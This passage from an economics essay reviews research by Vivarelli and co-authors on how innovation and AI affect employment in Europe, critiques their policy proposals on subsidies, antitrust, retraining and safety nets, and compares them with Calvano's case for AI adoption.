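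Both can be right because of the business-stealing effect, in which an innovative firm grows by taking customers from its rivals. Suppose an industry has two firms, each employing 100 people to make 100 units. One firm buys robots and now needs only 0.6 workers per unit. It cuts its price, total sales rise from 200 units to 210, and it captures 180 of them. It now employs 108 people, while its rival sells 30 units and employs 30. A study that compared the two firms would find that robots are associated with job growth, although the industry has lost 62 of its 200 jobs.

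Piva and Vivarelli cite a real case of this pattern in *Technological Change and Employment* (2017), the working-paper version of their study. Greenan and Guellec studied French manufacturing from 1986 to 1990 and found that innovating firms created more jobs than other firms. At the industry level, however, innovation reduced employment, and only product innovation created jobs.

Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz say that business stealing, where firms take sales from rivals, could account for all the gains at robot-using firms, but they don't show that it does. If the rivals are abroad, business stealing may even raise employment at home. Industry studies, by contrast, can understate job creation because they miss jobs that appear in other industries when customers spend what they save.

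The evidence on AI suppliers has the same weakness. Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues used firms' patents to study these suppliers in *AI technologies and employment* (2023) and again in 2024. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz summarise the result as a moderate positive effect on employment in the industries that patent AI. They give no figure for the effect, which could be far too small to offset job losses among AI users.

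A 2024 study by Arenas Díaz and co-authors found a less favourable result for Spanish manufacturing between 2005 and 2015. New products led to job losses in the firm's own industry and upstream, mainly for low-skilled workers, and had no significant effect on employment downstream. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz say this partly contradicts the pattern Dosi and colleagues found. The losses within an industry fit the substitution effect, since one firm's new product can take sales from another's. If the upstream result means that suppliers' new products reduce jobs at the manufacturers that buy them, it fits Vivarelli's theory too.

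A German study is harder to reconcile with his view. Lachenmaier and Rottmann followed manufacturing firms from 1982 to 2002 and found that process innovation added more jobs than product innovation.

Montobbio, Vivarelli and co-authors studied job losses by searching the text of American robotics patent applications for inventions meant to save labour. They found that transport, storage, packaging and moving objects were the most exposed activities. In a later study, they found lower employment and wages in the most exposed occupations. Patents record what inventors hope a robot will do, so the method identifies where firms might replace workers but not how many they have replaced.

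### Is Europe ready?

In their 2018 article, Piva and Vivarelli conclude that Europe is only partly "ready for the challenge" of their subtitle. They approve of the European Union's strategy of basing the economy on research and innovation, but they expect it to create jobs only in high-tech industries, while most European economies specialise in traditional ones. Their own estimates are slightly more encouraging, because R&D was also associated with job gains in medium-tech industries such as metals, plastics and textiles.

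Vivarelli expects AI to save labour in services such as finance and retail. Both are low-tech industries, meaning they spend less than 1% of their value added on R&D. In low-tech industries, R&D had no detectable effect on jobs and investment was associated with job losses, a combination that worries him.

However, the finding about research spending is weaker evidence of a European handicap than it looks. The low-tech industries in the sample spend on average about 0.25% of their value added on R&D, and the high-tech ones about 13%. Relative to the industry's size, a 10% rise in R&D spending is therefore about fifty times as much money in high-tech as in low-tech. Even if a euro of research created the same number of jobs everywhere, the percentage rise in low-tech employment would be too small to detect. The study shows that low-tech industries gain few jobs from the little research they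 do, but it doesn't show that more research there would create none.

Piva and Vivarelli also used a different statistical method for the three technology groups, because each had fewer observations. Dosi and colleagues decided against that method in their 2019 manuscript because it does not account for the possibility that firms choose their research and hiring together, since growing high-tech firms may do more of both.

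Europe's position also depends on how economists classify its industries. Piva and Vivarelli classify car making as high-tech because it spends 9% of value added on R&D, while Dosi and colleagues classify it as downstream, among the industries that mainly adopt other firms' technology.

In their latest work, *The KSTE + I approach and the advent of AI technologies* (D'Alessandro, Santarelli and Vivarelli, 2026), Vivarelli and his co-authors studied 287 European regions and counted start-ups that filed a patent in the year they were founded. Regions with more AI knowledge had more of these start-ups in AI-related industries, but not in other industries. This suggests that the new firms, and any jobs they bring, will gather where AI expertise already exists.

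The same three authors found a broader benefit in *The Interplay Between AI and Technological Relatedness in Shaping Regional Innovation* (D'Alessandro, Santarelli and Vivarelli, 2026), which covers patents in 302 regions from 1986 to 2021. A region with 10% more AI knowledge filed about 2% more patents outside AI, and the link held when they dropped the 20 technological fields closest to AI. AI also modestly reduced regions' dependence on fields close to their existing expertise. In a region with AI knowledge one standard deviation above the average, that closeness mattered about 15% less.

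The two results differ partly because one study counts new firms and the other counts patents from all inventors, including established companies. Together they suggest that AI can help existing inventors in many fields without yet producing new firms in those fields. Neither study measures employment, and the patent data end before generative AI became widespread.

Guarascio, Reljic and Stöllinger, in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, found that exposure to AI had a positive average effect on employment in European regions between 2011 and 2018. They measured exposure by the occupations people work in rather than the patents firms file, so the result is not limited to AI suppliers and counts against the view that jobs must be lost where AI is used. But more jobs need not mean a larger share of income for workers. *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* reports that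 each doubling of a region's AI innovation lowers labour's share of income by 0.5% to 1.6%, mainly because high- and medium-skilled workers earn less.

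## What policies does he propose, and would they work?

Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz want governments to support the firms that develop AI, keep markets competitive, and help the workers who lose their jobs when other firms adopt it. They set out this programme most fully in their 2025 article for IZA World of Labor. Each measure is meant to address a particular reason why markets may fail to replace lost jobs.

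| Measure | Problem it addresses | Evidence for the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Support for new products and AI suppliers | Process innovation alone removes jobs | Job growth at firms with AI patents; older studies of R&D |
| More demand for new goods | Firms that expect weak sales postpone hiring and investment | Theory and older national data |
| Antitrust | Dominant firms keep cost savings as profit | Theory and older national data |
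| Retraining and labour mobility | New jobs appear in other industries and occupations | Some American data on AI; older technologies |
| Safety nets | Firms that adopt AI may cut staff faster than others hire | Some data on AI, with mixed results; older studies of robots and machinery |

In 2025, the two authors cited no evaluation of any of these measures. Where they have evidence about AI, it shows that a problem may exist, but not whether the policy would solve it.

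### Subsidies for AI suppliers

Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz expect AI to create jobs mainly among its suppliers, so they would fund those firms' research and encourage start-ups that design and patent AI. But in the earlier example, the sale of one algorithm led the supplier to hire 30 people and let a bank do without 200 clerks, so subsidizing that supplier would speed up both changes.

A government that wanted more jobs overall would have to favour AI that creates new products over AI that cuts wage bills. The two authors ask for policies "targeted to specific novel products", but they admit that product and process innovation are hard to separate in services. Since they expect few jobs among AI suppliers, even a successful subsidy might not create many.

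Vivarelli's own research gives further reason for caution. *The Possible Adverse Impact of Innovation Subsidies*, which he wrote with Catozzella, used a survey of Italian manufacturers from 1998 to 2000 to examine whether public money made firms better at innovating or only made them spend more. It compared 389 firms that received support with 357 that did not. All of them had introduced new products but no new processes.

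The supported firms spent 5.6% of their sales revenue on innovation, against 4.0% for the others, and earned 28.9% of their revenue from new products, against 23.9%. Relative to revenue, they spent about 41% more on innovation but earned only 21% more from new products. On average, a supported firm earned about €10 from new products for each euro it spent on innovation, and an unsupported firm about €12. Catozzella and Vivarelli estimated that the supported firms would have earned €15 per euro without the subsidy. This estimate adjusts for differences between the two groups, including the chance that better or worse firms are more likely to get support.

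They called the subsidy counterproductive, but their figures do not establish this. A firm normally starts with its best projects, so extra money will lower its average return even if the extra projects are worthwhile. In the unadjusted figures, each extra euro of innovation spending was associated with about €3 of extra sales from new products. Whether those sales justified the subsidy depends on profits and on what the state paid. They did not measure either of these, or the effect on jobs.

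The adjusted estimate is also fragile. It relies on a model of which firms get support and which introduce only new products. The estimated correlation between the unexplained parts of those two outcomes is 0.9998, close to the maximum of 1. A correlation this high often means the data cannot support such a complicated model.

In an earlier study, *Is Subsidizing Entry An Optimal Policy?* (2002), Santarelli and Vivarelli followed new small firms in Italian electrical and electronic engineering. The firms were especially likely to close in their early years, and had to grow quickly to reach a size at which they were likely to survive. Santarelli and Vivarelli concluded that these results "radically question" subsidies for new firms. Some of the money goes to founders who would have started anyway (the deadweight effect), and some helps subsidised firms replace unsubsidised ones that may be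 better (the substitution effect). They also thought that subsidies hamper the growth new firms need after they enter.

Deadweight could be a serious problem with AI start-ups, because many newcomers were already patenting AI by 2016. But research grants have a better record than subsidies for founding a firm. Howell (2017) and Zhao and Ziedonis (2020) found that such grants helped high-tech start-ups in the United States. In Italy, Colombo and co-authors (2011) found that high-tech start-ups became more productive only when they had won their subsidies in a competition. This evidence favours competitive research grants over a general bonus for starting an AI company. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz don't say which they have in mind, and their 2025 survey cites neither of Vivarelli's subsidy studies.

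### Antitrust and demand

Lower prices replace jobs only if firms pass their savings on to customers, so Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz call for "a fierce antitrust policy" against the big technology companies. In the article for IZA World of Labor they list what it might include:

- narrower intellectual property rights, so that rivals can use and improve an invention sooner
- more open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify
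- limits on mergers and on purchases of innovative start-ups, which might otherwise grow into competitors
- rules on who owns large collections of data and on how many activities a platform company may combine

They list these measures in a single parenthesis and don't say how far any of them should go. In the conclusion of the 2026 version of the survey, they still ask governments to lower barriers to entry and reduce monopoly profits, but they no longer single out big technology companies.

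Most of the listed policies would increase competition among AI suppliers, which makes AI cheaper for the firms that buy it. In the earlier scrapping example, the owner would pay up to €60 per unit of yearly output for a new machine. If antitrust policy cut the price from €70 to €50, the owner would buy it and dismiss half the workers. Antitrust could therefore speed up job losses at first.

The jobs lost to AI come back only if the firms that adopt it also face competition, so that a bank, for example, has to turn its savings into lower charges. Competition among banks, insurers and shops therefore matters at least as much for employment as competition among AI companies. The general call for lower barriers to entry would cover these industries, but the detailed list of proposals is about technology companies.

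There is some conflict with the first measure too. Weaker patents reduce the reward for inventing the new products that the authors want to subsidise, and investors may put less money into start-ups if big companies can't buy them. But open-source AI makes it cheaper to found a company. The authors don't discuss these trade-offs.

Competition doesn't help if customers aren't buying, so Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz also want governments to raise firms' and households' demand for new products. At an elasticity of 1, the hypothetical firm in the first section still had nine fewer workers than its original 100 after it lowered its price. It would need about 10% more orders to rehire them.

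### Retraining

The IZA World of Labor article points out that the jobs that compensate for lost ones are often in other industries and occupations, so workers have to be able to move and learn. Extra orders do not help a dismissed clerk, for example, if the new jobs are for engineers. The article gives the historical example of telephone operators displaced by new technology in the 1920s and 1930s. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz consider retraining even more important now, because they expect AI to change the mix of tasks radically, with fewer repetitive tasks and more that require creativity.

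In the earlier illustration, technology displaced 1% of the workforce a year. If retraining cut the search for a new job from two years to one, unemployment would fall from 2% to 1%. This assumes that there are vacancies and that AI doesn't take over the new occupation while people are training for it.

In *The Skill Bias Effect of Technological and Organisational Change* (2005), Piva, Santarelli and Vivarelli found that organisational change, like new machinery, raises firms' demand for skilled workers. A factory that makes its staff responsible for quality and scheduling, for example, needs more capable people even if it buys no new equipment. If the same is true of AI, workers will need more than training in how to use the software.

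Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz cite some direct evidence that AI changes whom employers want. A study of American job advertisements from 2010 to 2018 by Acemoglu and co-authors found no clear effect on total employment in the industries and occupations exposed to AI, but did find a shift towards AI-related jobs. As a remedy, Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz ask for "proper education and training policies", but they don't say who should train whom or who should pay.

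### Safety nets, at home and abroad

For workers in industries that adopt AI, they recommend safety nets, such as unemployment benefits, and active labour market policies, which help people find or train for a new job. They wrote in 2025 that these policies "are necessary", and in 2026 that they "might be necessary".

The newer survey has more evidence of harm from AI itself. Bonfiglioli and co-authors found that between 2000 and 2020 exposure to AI reduced employment in American local labour markets, especially among low-skilled and production workers. Hui and co-authors found that after the release of generative AI such as ChatGPT, freelancers in the most affected occupations got less work on Upwork, an online marketplace. The European regional studies mostly suggest the opposite, so it is still unclear how many people will need help.

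That uncertainty matters less for safety nets than for the other measures. A government has to pay for a subsidy or a training centre before it knows whether the jobs will appear, but it pays unemployment benefits only to people who have lost their jobs. Benefits also support demand. In the first illustration, the dismissed workers lost £12 in wages. If the state borrowed to replace 60% of that, they could still spend about £7 while they looked for work.

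Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz complain that European initiatives put competitiveness and strategic autonomy ahead of possible harm to workers. They cite the Data Act and the Cybersecurity Act, but these are weak evidence because they deal with data access and digital security. A fair test of the complaint would require looking at European employment and training programmes.

Workers in poorer countries may have much less protection. In 2025 Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz warned that the countries most vulnerable to new technology are those that do routine work in assembly plants or traditional services, usually developing countries. They asked policymakers, particularly those at the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, to take this into account.

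The 2026 version explains how the harm could spread through international supply chains. A multinational may develop new products at its headquarters and introduce labour-saving processes in its plants abroad. In 2023, Reljic and co-authors found a similar division for robots, with any job gains in technologically advanced economies and the losses in weaker countries and regions. The rest of the programme does little about this. A call-centre worker outside Europe who loses a job to a chatbot developed and bought abroad gets no help from European subsidies or safety nets.

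### Should Europe invent AI or adopt it?

Emilio Calvano, an economist at Luiss University in Rome, argues in *IA e competitività* that Europe's main problem is adopting AI, not inventing it. The article appeared in July 2026 in the journal of Confindustria, the Italian employers' federation. Calvano expects general AI models to become a commodity with thin profit margins as open models spread and running costs fall. Most of the economic value would then come from the industries that use AI.

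Europe is far from meeting this standard. In 2025, about 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI, from 17% of small firms to 55% of large ones. In 2024, when 14% used AI for any purpose, only about 3% used it intensively in their core work.

Calvano explains the possible gains with a formula from Acemoglu's work:

$$\text{productivity gain} = \text{exposed} \times \text{worth adopting} \times \text{saving} \times \text{labour share}$$

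The terms are the share of tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks where using AI is profitable, the average saving when a firm uses it, and labour's share of costs. Acemoglu's values are roughly 20%, 23%, 27% and 57%, which give a gain of 0.7% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel prefer 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, which give 6.8%.

Under Vivarelli's framework, these numbers can also be used to estimate how much labour AI would save. If the saving is in working time, multiplying the first three terms gives the reduction in labour needed to produce the same output, which is 1.2% with Acemoglu's values and 12% with Aghion and Bunel's. If every hour saved led to dismissals, the higher figure would mean displacing about 1.2% of the workforce a year, slightly more than in the illustration above. In practice, growing firms would keep some of these workers to produce more. But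 the adoption that Calvano wants is process innovation, and the more it raises productivity, the more jobs the compensation mechanisms have to replace.

Calvano sees no settled evidence that AI reduces employment at the firms that adopt it, at least in the short run and with few exceptions. He cites Aldasoro and co-authors, who studied more than 12,000 European and American firms and found that AI raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. Vivarelli would object that firms using AI may take business from rivals, whose job losses such a study could miss. It is also early to judge, because so few firms use AI in their core work.

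However, one study in Vivarelli's own survey supports adoption. Aghion and co-authors found that automation increased employment in French manufacturing between 1994 and 2015, but only in industries open to international competition. A European exporter that refuses to automate may lose its customers to a foreign firm that does. The case for encouraging adoption is therefore stronger in export industries than in local banking or retail, where a growing firm is more likely to take customers from its neighbours.

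The best argument for supporting suppliers is that if European banks buy their AI from abroad, Europe loses clerks' jobs while the new jobs for data scientists go to another country. But if Calvano is right about thin margins, the makers of general models will not employ many people. He sees more promise in AI built on Europe's industrial data, such as records of how machines run and when they need repair, though he admits that nobody has shown Europe's data to be superior. A firm that sells maintenance software based on such data is an AI supplier in Vivarelli's sense, so both economists could support it.

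They also agree about skills. Among EU firms that had considered AI but were not using it in 2025, 71% cited a lack of relevant skills and only 21% said AI was not useful to them. Management also matters. Calvano cites a study by Bick and co-authors which found that, among workers whose employers gave them neither AI tools nor training, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it and 10% if not. With tools but no encouragement, the share was only 21%. This fits the earlier finding by Piva, Santarelli and Vivarelli that how a firm organises work affects the skills it needs.

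Calvano would also use public purchasing, which amounts to more than 15% of the EU's GDP, to create early markets for new technology. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz recommend raising demand for new products, and this is one practical way to do it. Calvano would have governments insist on systems that work together and let customers move their data or change supplier, which would also weaken the dominant platforms without an antitrust case. He calls retraining and support for displaced workers a central question but leaves it for separate discussion, whereas Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz treat it as a necessary part of adoption.
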